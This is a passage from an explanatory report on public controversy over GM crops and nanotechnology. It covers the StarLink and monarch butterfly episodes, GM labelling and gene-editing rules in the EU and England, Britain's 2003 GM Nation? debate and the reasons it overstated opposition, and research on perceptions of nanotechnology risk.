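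The United States then had its own alarming news. In May 1999 the entomologist John Losey and colleagues at Cornell University published a short paper in *Nature* on monarch butterflies. They dusted milkweed leaves, the only food of monarch caterpillars, with pollen from Bt maize, which carries a bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to certain insects. After four days, 56 percent of the caterpillars on these leaves were alive, compared with all of those on leaves with ordinary maize pollen or none.

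McInerney, Bird and Nucci (2004), in *The Flow of Scientific Knowledge from Lab to the Lay Public*, treat the monarch paper as an American case of social amplification. They searched 19 major newspapers and more than 400 magazines from 1992 to 2002, and describe 1999 as a turning point for coverage of GM food. In their view, press releases made a small laboratory experiment seem to show much more than the paper claimed. The monarch is a familiar and popular insect, so the story was easy to picture and had a high signal value, meaning that if the pollen killed butterflies, people could suspect that regulators had failed to check for other harms.

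The experiment could not show how much pollen caterpillars encountered in the field. Several research teams measured this over the next two years, and in 2001 Mark Sears and colleagues concluded that the effect on monarch populations was negligible. One type of Bt maize did have pollen toxic enough to worry about, but farmers planted little of it and its makers were withdrawing it. The alarm was useful because it exposed a gap in the evidence that researchers then filled.

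Control failed more seriously with StarLink, another Bt maize. In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency allowed farmers to grow it only for animal feed and industrial use, because its insecticidal protein broke down slowly in digestion and might cause allergies. In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced that a laboratory had found StarLink in supermarket taco shells. Kraft recalled the shells within days, and companies eventually recalled about 300 products. Farmers had planted StarLink on less than 1 percent of the country's maize land, but ordinary grain handling had spread it widely.

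The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tested blood from 17 people who reported allergic reactions and found no sign that StarLink had caused them, though the test could not rule out every possible allergy. The economic losses to farmers who had never planted StarLink are easier to establish. Colin Carter and Aaron Smith estimated in 2007 that the contamination lowered American maize prices by almost 7 percent for at least a year, and these farmers won a settlement of about $110 million.

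Yet American farmers kept planting more GM crops. According to surveys by the US Department of Agriculture, GM varieties made up 25 percent of the country's maize in 2000, 26 percent in 2001 and 40 percent in 2003. Their share of soya rose from 54 percent in 2000 to 81 percent in 2003. The small rise for maize in 2001 may reflect brief caution after StarLink.

American opinion was less settled than these figures suggest. McInerney and colleagues cite surveys in which Americans divided almost evenly between approval and disapproval of GM food, and many did not know how common it was. Dan Glickman, leaving office as US agriculture secretary in early 2001, warned that biotechnology would land on the next secretary "big time". McInerney and colleagues also report that, of 1,524 news items counted over 20 years, four times as many appeared in international English-language sources as in the American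 press. That ratio depends heavily on how many foreign sources the count included, so it is weak evidence of how much the average newspaper covered the subject.

### Why the two sides of the Atlantic differed

George Gaskell, Martin Bauer and colleagues compared Europe and the United States in *Worlds Apart?*, published in *Science* in July 1999. They used a European survey from 1996 and an American one from 1997, along with newspaper coverage and policy from 1984 to 1996. Europeans were less favourable to GM food than Americans, but people in both places were more positive about medical uses of genetic engineering. Americans had more trust in their regulators.

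Europeans did better than Americans on questions about basic biology, so ignorance did not explain the difference. But Europeans were also more likely to hold threatening images of GM food, such as the belief that eating it could alter a person's genes. Coverage was heavier in Europe, and Gaskell and colleagues suggested that the amount of coverage of a technical dispute may itself make people wary, even when much of it is favourable.

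The surveys were done before the intense media coverage of 1999, so that coverage cannot have created the gap. But the European fieldwork took place some months after the BSE announcement of March 1996, so the comparison cannot separate a general difference in trust from the effect of one scandal. The comparison also describes only attitudes, which are not enough on their own to explain the difference in law.

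*Trust in regulators* fits the survey, but StarLink is a difficult case for it. The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on farmers and grain merchants to keep the maize separate, and they failed. If trust alone had protected GM crops in the United States, this failure should have threatened them. Perhaps trust survived because companies and agencies removed the products quickly, or because nobody had clearly fallen ill. Europe's regulators, by contrast, had recently faced the BSE crisis.

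*Food scares* help to explain the timing in Britain but explain the pattern across Europe less well. Britain had by far the worst BSE epidemic, yet its government was not among the five that blocked approvals. Denmark passed a law on genetic engineering in 1986, ten years before the BSE announcement. The United States had food scares too. In 1993, *E. coli* in undercooked hamburgers killed four children, but people did not connect the outbreak with officials' assurances about a new technology.

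Farm and trade interests partly explain what happened afterwards. Many American growers had already bought GM seed and would have lost money from a ban, and their exports gave the US government a reason to defend the crops abroad. Few European farmers grew GM crops, though Spain kept planting insect-resistant maize, which dealt with a real pest there. Protectionism alone doesn't explain Europe's position, because large European companies also sold GM seed and the EU continued to import GM soya.

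A hostile public could stop new crops in Europe mainly because opponents there only had to prevent a new approval. They could work through a national regulator, a minority of governments or a national ban. Americans also had many places to block a decision, in Congress and the courts, but American opponents needed a new decision because they were trying to add restrictions to crops already on sale. This difference mattered more than the number of points at which a decision could be blocked.

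The Commission overrode reluctant governments in 1997 and again after 2004, so the European veto was not automatic either. In the years between, public concern and falling demand made an override politically difficult. Thomas Bernauer and Erika Meins made a similar argument in *Technological Revolution Meets Policy and the Market* (2003). They argued that worried consumers gave campaigners influence over retailers, that retailers broke with the biotechnology companies, and that the EU's many levels of government gave campaigners places to use that influence.

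### What labels did in Vermont

Food companies had long warned that a compulsory GM label would frighten shoppers. Vermont offered a test when it became the first American state to require such labels, in July 2016. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, compared surveys of Vermont residents with national surveys taken before and after the law came in. They had more than 7,800 responses. Their estimate is a difference in differences:

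effect of labels = (change in opposition in Vermont) − (change in opposition nationally)

Subtracting the national change removes influences that affected everyone, such as a national news story. Opposition to GM food in Vermont fell by 19 percent relative to the national trend. This is a proportional fall in the level of opposition, so it does not mean that 19 in every 100 residents changed their minds.

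Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels gave people a sense of control. But only Vermont had the law, so anything else that changed opinion only there at the time could have affected the result. The policy lasted only weeks before Congress replaced it with a national standard, which took full effect in 2022. Some large companies had begun to print the Vermont wording on packets nationwide, which would tend to hide part of any effect because the comparison group was exposed to labels too.

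The study does not show that labels would have calmed Europe. In Vermont, the labelled food stayed on the shelves, and shoppers could see that it was the food they already ate. In Europe, most GM food had left the shelves before the 2003 rules applied. A label can make a technology ordinary if retailers keep selling the product, but it can also keep the product off the market if retailers decide to avoid the label.

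### Is approved GM food safe?

The main scientific bodies agree that GM foods now on the market are as safe to eat as their conventional equivalents. The most thorough review, *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, drew on about 900 studies and found no convincing evidence that commercial GM crops carried greater health risks than other crops. The committee also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten very little. Rates of cancer, obesity, diabetes and several other conditions showed no difference that GM food would explain.

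A comparison of whole populations could miss a small or rare effect, and the committee acknowledged that many of the animal studies were small. But the evidence comes from several methods, and a large effect would be hard to miss. A European Commission review of 130 EU-funded research projects also concluded in 2010 that genetic engineering was not in itself riskier than conventional plant breeding.

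Some researchers reject the word "consensus". In a 2015 statement, Angelika Hilbeck and colleagues argued that the evidence was too mixed for any general claim of safety. They have a point about future crops, because a new gene could produce a toxin or an allergen, so assessors have to check each crop. StarLink failed to get approval for human food because of this concern. Evidence about eating GM crops also does not show how they affect farming. The National Academies committee found that heavy reliance on a single weedkiller had produced resistant weeds, a serious problem for growers.

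### What each side counts as the cost

Supporters of GM crops point to benefits that Europe gave up. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014) and found that, on average, adopting GM crops raised yields by 22 percent and farmers' profits by 68 percent, and cut pesticide use by 37 percent. The gains were larger in developing countries, so European farmers could not have expected as much. Companies left as well. The German firm BASF waited more than 13 years for approval of its Amflora starch potato, received it in 2010, and withdrew the potato in 2012. It also moved the headquarters of its plant science business to North Carolina.

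The largest claimed harm comes from the delay of golden rice, a GM rice that contains a source of vitamin A. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay. They assumed that the rice was ready by 2002 and that opposition held it back. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover have argued that breeders also struggled to develop varieties that performed well in farmers' fields. European law did not govern rice in India, although European campaigns influenced the debate there.

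Opponents of GM crops think Europe's laws protect choices that the market would not have. Organic producers need to keep GM material out of their supply chains to stay certified, and they cannot do that unless someone tells them where it is. Opponents also object to patents, which can stop farmers from saving seed and give a few companies power over what growers may plant. These objections would remain even if every GM crop were safe.

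The strict rules may have worked against the second of these aims. A 2011 survey of large seed companies, commissioned by their trade association, put the average cost of bringing a GM trait to market at $136 million, including about $35 million for meeting regulatory requirements. Industry has reason to stress such costs, but even a much lower figure would exclude most small breeders and public laboratories. European rules kept patented GM seed out of most European fields while making it harder for all but the largest companies to develop an alternative.

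### How long the rules lasted

The rules for older GM crops have lasted more than two decades, longer than the intense public worry. In a 2010 Eurobarometer survey, 66 percent of Europeans said they were worried about GM organisms in food or drink. In 2019 the figure was 27 percent, but respondents in 2010 had rated their worry about each hazard, while those in 2019 chose the topics that concerned them most from a list. Someone who disliked GM food but worried more about pesticides could count as concerned in 2010 and not in 2019, so the two figures cannot show how far concern fell. Only 21 percent had heard of genome editing in 2019, and 4 percent chose it as a main concern.

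The law has changed on gene editing, which can alter a plant's own genes at a chosen point without adding any from another species. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that organisms made with new mutagenesis techniques came under the existing GM law. Breeders therefore faced the full GM procedure even for a change that could have arisen naturally.

The European Commission proposed new rules in 2023, and Parliament and member states adopted them on 17 June 2026. Regulation 2026/1388 came into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and the old GM rules govern these plants until then. The regulation covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis, which edits existing genes, or by cisgenesis, which adds genes that conventional breeders could have used. It divides them into two categories, NGT-1 and NGT-2, after "new genomic techniques". England has a separate system for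 what it calls precision-bred organisms:

| | EU: NGT-1 plants | EU: NGT-2 plants | England: precision-bred organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic changes | Limited changes that conventional breeding could have produced | More extensive or complex changes | Changes that traditional breeding could have produced |
| Before food goes on sale | Authorities verify the category | Risk assessment and authorisation | Ministers confirm the status and authorise the food |
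| GM label on food | No | Yes | No |

Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reports that Parliament insisted that plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides could not be NGT-1. These two traits made the first GM crops profitable and controversial. *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*, from ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, adds that organic farmers may not use NGT-1 or NGT-2 plants and that governments may still ban planting NGT-2 crops. Breeders can patent the plants, except for traits that occur in nature, and farmers keep the right to save and replant seed, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026).

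So the old objections influenced even a law meant to relax the rules. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls it the most radical change to EU rules on GM organisms in three decades. Critics object most to the loss of labels and tracing for NGT-1 food. ARGE Gentechnik-frei's *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026), a statement from Austria's GM-free food industry, argues that this takes away consumers' freedom to choose and makes business much harder for GM-free producers. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that Slovakia and a group led by a German organic plant-breeding association have brought separate cases against the regulation in the EU's courts.

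England had legislated first, with an Act in 2023 and detailed regulations in 2025, and labelling was disputed there too. A campaign group, two organic farmers and a food journalist challenged the regulations in the High Court. *Beyond GM & Ors v Secretary of State* (Johnson, 2026) records their complaint that a public register is no substitute for a label in a shop. The government replied that the register was enough and that organic farmers could protect their crops with existing methods, such as buffer strips.

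On 4 June 2026 the court held the food and feed rules unlawful on the ground of irrationality. Ministers had made them mistakenly believing that the Act gave them no power to require labels, according to Case (2026), in *Minister misled on gene editing labelling rules*. The judge did not find the food unsafe. Solicitors Journal's *Beyond GM v Secretary of State* notes the underlying scientific advice that precision-bred organisms present no greater risk than traditionally bred ones. The court left the remedy to a hearing due in November. The campaign group GMWatch reports in *Court papers reveal Defra's secret bid* that the government decided within weeks of the ruling to keep its policy of not requiring labels.

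A new food trade agreement with the EU may matter more than the court case. Under the European Commission's draft *Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom*, Britain would follow EU rules on GM organisms, except in areas the agreement specifically exempts. Morrison (2026), in *Has agri-food innovation taken a bullet?*, reports that England's system will remain until 2028 but that its future after that is uncertain. The UK Government expects the agreement to apply from 1 March 2028, four and a half months before the EU's lighter rules begin. Without an exemption or a transitional arrangement, the GM law that both sides had decided to relax could apply to gene-edited crops in England during those months.

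## GM Nation?, the British public debate of 2003

In 2003 the British government invited the public to discuss whether farmers should grow GM crops. By then the supermarkets had dropped GM ingredients, and campaigners had attacked trial fields. One GM maize already had European marketing approval and needed only British clearances. The debate, called GM Nation?, was almost the opposite of upstream engagement, because opinions had hardened and a product was ready.

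The idea for the debate came from the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, which advised the government on the social and political side of GM farming. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, accepted it in 2002 and announced that the debate would run in parallel with a review of the science and a study of costs and benefits. An independent steering board chaired by Malcolm Grant ran the debate, and its members held a wide range of views on GM.

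The government first set aside £250,000 for the debate. Hagan's *Public debate or PR stunt?* reports that the government's own advisers called this "derisory" and warned that the exercise could look like public relations. Ministers later offered more, and the Open University's *The GM Nation? debate* puts the final budget at £500,000. The main events lasted only six weeks, from 3 June to 18 July 2003.

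### The meetings, the questionnaire and the closed groups

The organizers began by asking ordinary people what the debate should be about. In November 2002 they held nine workshops of 16 to 20 people, eight of them for people who were not active on the issue, and used the results to write the questions. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, the debate's official evaluators, describe what followed in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (2005). They worked unpaid because the budget did not cover an evaluation.

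Anyone could attend the open meetings. Six large, professionally run events drew about 1,000 people. Councils and other big organizations hosted about 40 more, and local groups arranged over 600. The organizers estimated total attendance at 20,000. People also returned 36,557 questionnaires, on paper or online, saying whether they agreed with 13 statements about GM crops and food.

The steering board knew that such volunteers might not be typical, so it recruited 77 people who had no significant involvement in the issue and were chosen to reflect the make-up of the population. It put them into ten closed groups, each of which met twice, two weeks apart. Between meetings, members read whatever they liked about GM, including official material, and kept diaries of what they found. They completed the questionnaire at the start and again at the second meeting.

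Respondents to the open questionnaires were overwhelmingly hostile to GM. GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003) reprints the board's analysis, in which 54 percent of respondents never wanted GM crops grown in the United Kingdom and 2 percent would accept them in any circumstances. Only 8 percent were happy to eat GM food. The board concluded that people were generally uneasy about GM and that few supported early commercial planting.

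### How self-selection changed the result

The evaluators commissioned the polling company MORI to put the same attitude questions to a representative sample of 1,363 people just after the debate ended. Ipsos' *GM Food* gives the results, which differ greatly from the open questionnaire on some questions and very little on others:

| Statement | Agreed in the open questionnaire | Agreed in the representative survey |
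|---|---|---|
| We do not know enough about the long-term health effects of GM food | 93% | 85% |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |
| GM crops could benefit the environment, through less use of chemicals | 14% | 44% |
| GM crops could benefit consumers, through cheaper food | 14% | 45% |

Take the statement about developing countries. In the representative survey, 56 percent agreed with it and 44 percent did not, counting those who were unsure. Imagine a town of 10,000 people divided in the same way, with 5,600 who agree and 4,400 who don't. Suppose that 1 percent of those who agree fill in the form, compared with 8.5 percent of everyone else. The organizers then receive 56 forms that agree and 374 that don't:

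share agreeing = 56 / (56 + 374) = 13%

Nobody in the town has changed their mind, but the share rejecting or doubting the benefit seems to have risen from 44 percent to 87 percent, the figure from the open questionnaire. The real response rates were far lower, since fewer than one Briton in a thousand returned a form. But the share depends only on the ratio between the groups' response rates, so collecting ten times as many forms would not have corrected the error.

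Self-selection may not explain the whole gap. MORI interviewed people face to face, which may have led some to give milder answers. The debate could also have changed opinions, although nearly three-quarters of those who returned forms said it had not changed theirs.

The volunteers and the wider public had similar views on whether scientists knew enough about the health effects of GM food, but they disagreed widely about whether GM crops had any use. As in the surveys from 1999, believing that GM food offered no benefit distinguished its firmest opponents better than worrying about its safety did. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making*, concluded that British opinion was fragmented, with considerable ambivalence alongside outright opposition.

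### Ambivalence was not support

In the representative survey, 36 percent opposed GM food, 13 percent supported it and 39 percent did neither. Because the questions were different, the 36 percent cannot be compared directly with the 54 percent in the open debate who never wanted GM crops grown. But it suggests that the open debate overstated outright opposition.

The biotechnology industry's spokesman, Paul Rylott, went further, saying that in statistically valid surveys people could see why other countries grew GM crops so widely. More than half of the people surveyed said they had mixed feelings, but the survey gives little reason to count the undecided as potential supporters. It found that 42 percent thought the risks of GM food outweighed the benefits, while 20 percent thought the reverse. Only 19 percent were confident that the government regulated GM food adequately, and 79 percent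 wanted regulators separate from government.

MORI had asked the same question about support and opposition in February of that year. By late summer, opposition had fallen from 56 to 36 percent and support from 14 to 13 percent, so the people who stopped opposing GM food had become undecided.

The closed groups show how such people might react as they learned more. According to the Open University, members tended to start without a fixed position. They wanted GM crops delayed rather than permanently banned, and were more willing than the volunteers to see benefits. After two weeks they were more convinced of the medical benefits but also more worried about the risks, especially long-term effects on health. This counts against the belief, common among officials at the time, that people oppose a technology because they lack information.

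The closed groups are better evidence on this point than the open questionnaire. In the questionnaire, people who were more involved were also more hostile, but hostile people may have been more likely to get involved. In the closed groups, the same people answered twice, a fortnight apart. Still, there were only 77 of them. There was also no comparison group, so news coverage or the discussions themselves may have caused the change.

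The board also used the closed groups as a check on the open meetings, and argued that the wider public was not completely different from the activists. Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend disputed this in a letter to *Nature*. The organizers then played down the claim and stressed how the groups' views had developed.

### The other evidence

The science review appeared in July 2003. A panel of 26, chaired by the government's chief scientific adviser, judged the risk to human health from existing GM crops very low, but said regulators should assess each crop separately. It could not predict how the weedkillers used with some GM crops would affect wildlife over the long term. The economic study, by the prime minister's Strategy Unit, found that existing GM crops could offer some advantages to British farmers, but public attitudes and retailers' policies would limit the gains. Later GM crops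 might be worth much more.

The farm-scale trials tested the effect on wildlife. They began after the wildlife adviser English Nature raised concerns about crops that GM companies had altered to survive powerful weedkillers. Researchers compared these crops with conventional ones in working fields. They published results for three crops in October 2003, which UK Parliament's *GM crops in the UK* (2004) summarizes:

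| Crop | Effect of the GM version on farmland wildlife, compared with the conventional crop |
|---|---|
| Beet | Worse for many groups: fewer weeds, insects and weed seeds |
| Spring oilseed rape | Worse for many groups, for the same reasons |
| Maize | Better for many groups: more weeds and weed seeds, and at times more butterflies and bees |

The differences came from how farmers controlled weeds. With GM beet and rape they could kill weeds more thoroughly, which left less for insects and birds to eat. The maize result was obviously weaker because many farmers had sprayed the conventional maize with atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the EU was about to phase out, so GM maize may have looked good only by comparison. Beckett relied on a later analysis in *Nature* that tried to answer this objection.

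People at the meetings had none of the trial results. Andrew George, a Liberal Democrat MP, wanted the government to rerun the debate once all the evidence was available, according to the Green Liberal Democrats' *GM public debate was a fig leaf* (2003).

### The decision of March 2004

Beckett announced the government's policy on 9 March 2004 (Hansard, 2004). Britain would oppose commercial growing of the GM beet and oilseed rape anywhere in the EU if they were grown with the weed control used in the trials. It would agree in principle to the maize, a variety called Chardon LL, on two conditions. Farmers would have to grow it as in the trials or in some other way that did not harm the environment. The variety's owner would have to study how weedkiller use on conventional maize was changing and submit new evidence if it wanted to renew the European approval in 2006.

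John Whittingdale, for the Conservatives, asked why the government had held a debate and then ignored it. He said, incorrectly, that the debate had shown 90 percent of the public to be against commercial planting. Among respondents, who were not a representative sample of the public, 54 percent wanted a permanent ban. Beckett replied that the commission had wanted to learn the range of people's concerns and questions, and had never intended a referendum.

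The German company Bayer withdrew Chardon LL within weeks, calling the conditions too restrictive, according to the Mail & Guardian's *GM ban gives time to reflect* (2004). Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Approval and withdrawal of GM crops in the UK* (2004) welcomed the news that nobody would realistically grow a GM crop commercially in Britain for several years. In early 2005 the government closed the commission that had proposed the debate, because it had little left to advise on with no GM crops in prospect.

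It is hard to identify anything the debate changed in these decisions. The government rejected beet and oilseed rape because of the trials, and accepted the maize despite the debate. The debate did not delay planting either, since the industry had already agreed to wait for the trial results. Rowe and colleagues judged its influence minor and found no clear input from it in later policy.

Taylor-Gooby, in *Social Divisions of Trust*, gives the debate more credit, arguing that the views expressed in it seemed to help turn the government from the course it first preferred. Some evidence supports this. Beckett cited the debate, along with other evidence of public opinion, as showing that people wanted caution, strong regulation and clear labels. She also promised legally backed rules for keeping GM and other crops apart, and said that the GM industry would have to pay for any scheme to compensate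 neighbouring farmers. But the commission had already recommended rules of this kind, and the conditions that Bayer objected to came from the wildlife trials. Public hostility made GM crops less attractive to sell in Britain, but ministers and retailers knew about it well before June 2003.

### Captured, ignored or badly designed?

The biotechnology companies' trade body claimed that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80 percent of the questionnaires, and that cluster analysis proved it, as the journalist McCarthy reported. The steering board's own cluster analysis put 47 percent of respondents in a group "implacably" opposed to GM and 32 percent in one "somewhat" opposed. These add up to 79 percent, which may be where the claim came from. But cluster analysis only groups people whose answers are alike, so it cannot show whether anyone told them what to write. When the board checked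 200 written answers for signs of organization, it found three that reproduced the same list of questions.

Campaigners could still affect the result without dictating answers, by encouraging their supporters to turn up, which is legitimate in an open debate. Vivian Moses of CropGen, an industry-funded lobby group, complained that opponents of GM had organized and chaired many of the meetings. At one point, the evaluators found that an anti-GM group's website had the most up-to-date list of local events. Some participants at the large meetings were disappointed that too few supporters of GM came for a proper argument.

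Others believed that the government had decided before the debate began. Grant denied this, saying that ministers had promised in writing to keep an open mind. Leaked minutes later showed that a cabinet committee approved the maize in February 2004 while noting that the public was unlikely to be receptive. The minutes are good evidence that ministers were willing to go against public opinion, but they cannot show that ministers had decided before the debate, which took place months earlier.

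The evaluators mostly criticised the debate's design. Tom Horlick-Jones, in FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004), called the debate "an enormously important experiment" but said that such exercises need careful planning and more time. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues (2006), in *On evaluating the GM Nation?*, blamed tight limits on time and money, political pressure and a lack of expertise in designing debates. A parliamentary committee called the debate "an opportunity missed" because it had reached few people beyond those who already held views. These explanations fit the evidence better than a plot by either side. The government paid for an open debate, which attracts people with strong opinions, and then had no agreed way of using what they said.

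### Why success was hard to measure

The steering board gave the evaluators a list of the debate's objectives only after the first workshop. Some, such as being "innovative", were impossible to measure, and the board's indicators of success did not match its objectives. The evaluators therefore judged the debate's success by three sets of standards: the board's aims, the participants' views of what was good or bad, and criteria from earlier research, such as whether the participants were representative and whether the debate influenced policy.

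Participants generally enjoyed the large meetings and thought the organizers had run them fairly, and many valued what they had learned. But by the research criteria, the debate did badly on representation, resources and influence.

Influence is especially hard to assess, because effects may appear years later and may have other causes. Evaluators often judge the process instead, assuming that a well-run exercise is more likely to have good results. That assumption is doubtful here, because even a perfectly representative debate might not have changed the decisions of March 2004.

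The evaluators could observe only two of the ten closed groups and a few of the local meetings. When they noticed flaws during the debate, they kept quiet, because intervening would have altered the experiment they were assessing. The board had to publish its report ten weeks after the debate ended, and the full evaluation did not appear until February 2004, the month before Beckett's statement.

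In the MORI survey, 77 percent thought that debates like GM Nation? would be useful for other new technologies. Pidgeon (2004) reported this figure in *Perceptions and Public Policy* and asked how ministers should choose when science, economics and public debate support different decisions, a question that was unanswered when GM Nation? started. He also described upstream engagement, which was already under discussion for nanotechnology.

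## Why the feared backlash against nanotechnology did not come

While Britain held its GM debate in 2003, officials in London and Brussels were worrying about nanotechnology. Few products beyond sunscreens and electronics used it, but some people had already theorized that it could end the world.

The American engineer Eric Drexler set out the theory in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which imagined molecular machines that could build copies of themselves. Suppose that a machine takes 1,000 seconds to make a copy, and that every copy then does the same. Ten hours allow 36 doublings:

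2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion machines

If the machines never ran out of raw material, they would outweigh the Earth within two days. This became known as the "grey goo" problem.

In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and urged scientists to give up the most dangerous research. Michael Crichton's best-selling novel *Prey* (2002) described a swarm of tiny machines that escapes from a laboratory and hunts people. In 2003 the ETC Group, a Canada-based campaigning organization that had also fought GM crops, called for a worldwide moratorium. Speakers at a meeting in the European Parliament made a similar demand, and Prince Charles raised the subject in Britain.

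Officials had money at stake, because the EU had raised its spending on nanotechnology research from about €45 million a year to a total of €1.3 billion for 2002 to 2006. Jaspers quotes the head of the European Commission's research programme, who complained in 2003 that the field was attracting "polemics and fears". The comparison with GM crops was reasonable because both technologies were invisible, scientifically uncertain and open to the charge of tampering with nature, and large companies in unpopular industries were developing them.

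### From grey goo to particle toxicity

In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the risks of nanotechnology. Corporate Watch (2004), a group critical of large companies, thought the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, wanted to "park" the controversy by having eminent scientists declare the technology safe. Newspapers had pursued him over GM food in 1999.

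The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) dismissed the fear of self-replicating machines but did not declare nanotechnology safe. It concentrated on manufactured nanoparticles, which were already in products on sale. A familiar substance can behave differently in very small pieces, partly because it has far more surface on which to react. Cutting a cube with 1-millimetre sides into cubes with 10-nanometre sides leaves the weight unchanged but multiplies the surface area by 100,000. Some particles may also be small enough to pass from the lungs into the blood, or from the blood into the brain. Safety tests on the ordinary form of a substance are therefore a poor guide to the safety of its nano form.

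The two academies recommended that factories and laboratories treat nanoparticles "as if they were hazardous", that regulators treat them as new chemicals, and that scientific committees assess them before companies put them in consumer products. Corporate Watch thought the report vindicated the critics.

Attention had begun to shift before the report appeared. In 2003 a Greenpeace report and the German parliament's technology office had pointed out similarities between asbestos fibres and carbon nanotubes, tiny hollow cylinders of carbon. But the academies' authority helped to settle what the argument was about. *A Longitudinal Study of Newspaper and Wire Service Coverage of Nanotechnology Risks* (Friedman and Egolf, 2011) found "runaway technology" in half of the British articles on nanotechnology's risks. Most of these appeared in 2003 and 2004, and later articles were mainly about scientific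 studies and regulation. Drexler also argued in 2004 that manufacturing at the nanoscale did not require self-replicating machines.

The new subject was more credible than grey goo but much less dramatic. Toxicologists could at least begin to investigate whether a sunscreen ingredient passes through skin, whereas they had no swarm of nanorobots to study.

### What people knew and what newspapers printed

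Most people were unaware of the debate about nanotechnology. In 2009 Terre Satterfield and colleagues pooled 22 studies of public opinion from North America, Europe and Japan. As Pidgeon, Harthorn and Satterfield (2011) report in *Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions and Communication*, just over half of respondents said they knew nothing at all about nanotechnology, with the share ranging from 25 to 71 percent across the 11 surveys that asked. In the nine surveys that asked people to weigh risks against benefits, an average of 44 percent were unsure, but in seven of them more people said the benefits outweighed the risks than said the opposite.

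Those favourable answers were not firm support, because people who have never thought about a subject tend to make up an opinion when a pollster asks for one. Their answers then depend heavily on the wording of the question and their general feelings about technology. Awareness did not rise steadily as products reached the shops, either. *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* (Besley, 2010) reports annual American surveys in which 42 percent of people had heard nothing about nanotechnology in 2006, 49 percent in 2008 and 37 percent in 2009. By mid-2010 manufacturers were advertising more than 1,000 consumer products as using nanotechnology.

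Newspapers gave people little reason to learn more. Friedman and Egolf searched coverage from 2000 to 2009 in 20 American and 9 British or Irish newspapers and two wire services. They found 367 articles that mentioned a health or environmental risk of nanotechnology, fewer than 37 a year. In early 1999, eleven British newspapers printed about 53 articles on GM food every week. Some of those articles had nothing to do with risk, so a fairer comparison is with every article that mentioned nanotechnology. There were about 6,200 of these in ten years, or 12 a week, in almost three times as many publications.

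Only 4 percent of the risk articles appeared on a front page. The average American article shrank from 1,188 words in 2004 to 554 in 2009. By then, almost all the American science writers who had covered the subject had left their newspapers. This may have unintentionally reduced the perceived risk. The Wilson Center's *Nanotechnology Doesn't Make News* describes a survey of American coverage in which 71 percent of items mentioned a benefit and 24 percent mentioned a risk, most commonly that of losing money on an investment.

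Unusually, university scientists and engineers were the leading source of warnings in Friedman and Egolf's articles, ahead of environmental and consumer groups. They were also the leading source of reassurance.

Dietram Scheufele, Elizabeth Corley and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2007, when they put the same questions to 1,015 members of the public and 363 leading American nanotechnology researchers. According to Nanowerk's *Some nanotechnology risks worry scientists more than the public* (2007), the researchers were more optimistic about the benefits but worried more than the public about pollution and new health problems. The public worried more about the other five risks on the list, including lost jobs and invisible surveillance devices. Scheufele explained that the scientists were saying "we don't know" rather than reporting known dangers. The result may depend on which experts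 take part, since a European comparison found that laypeople saw more risk than experts from companies did.

### What happened when people learned more

Many supporters of nanotechnology expected people to like it more as they learned about it, because polls showed that the best-informed people were the most favourable. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) tested this with about 1,850 American adults. Everyone read a two-sentence definition, and about 350 people also read one paragraph on possible benefits and another on possible risks, in random order. The researchers compared the two groups instead of asking the same people twice, because people who have just read something may change their answers to seem open-minded.

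*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) found that information about nanotechnology divided people by cultural outlook and did not make them more favourable overall. The researchers had measured outlook with 30 questions about how society should work. People who valued individual freedom and respected established authority tended to focus on the benefits, while those who valued equality and community tended to focus on the risks. Support among the well-informed therefore seems to have largely reflected the kind of person who reads about new technology, rather than what they learned.

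One of the researchers, John Gastil, predicted in a statement from the Nanotechnology Project that if nanotechnology became better known, attitudes might divide as they had over nuclear power and climate change. It never became well known enough to test this. The experiment measured only people's first reaction to two paragraphs, and in several citizens' workshops, most participants remained positive after hours of discussion. Still, the experiment suggests that public ignorance of nanotechnology was part of the reason there was no backlash.

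Labels were another way in which people might have learned about nanotechnology. Siegrist and Keller (2011), in *Labeling of Nanotechnology Consumer Products Can Influence Risk and Benefit Perceptions*, posted a picture of an invented sunscreen to Swiss households, and 1,382 people replied. Some saw an ordinary bottle. Others saw one with a label stating that it contained synthetic nanoparticles, with or without further information. They rated the health risk and benefit of regular use from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high):

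| What people saw | Average risk rating | Average benefit rating |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 2.76 | 4.09 |
| Label | 3.27 | 3.89 |
| Label, with a statement that healthy skin keeps the particles out | 3.32 | 3.64 |
| Label, with a description of the benefits | 3.10 | 4.05 |

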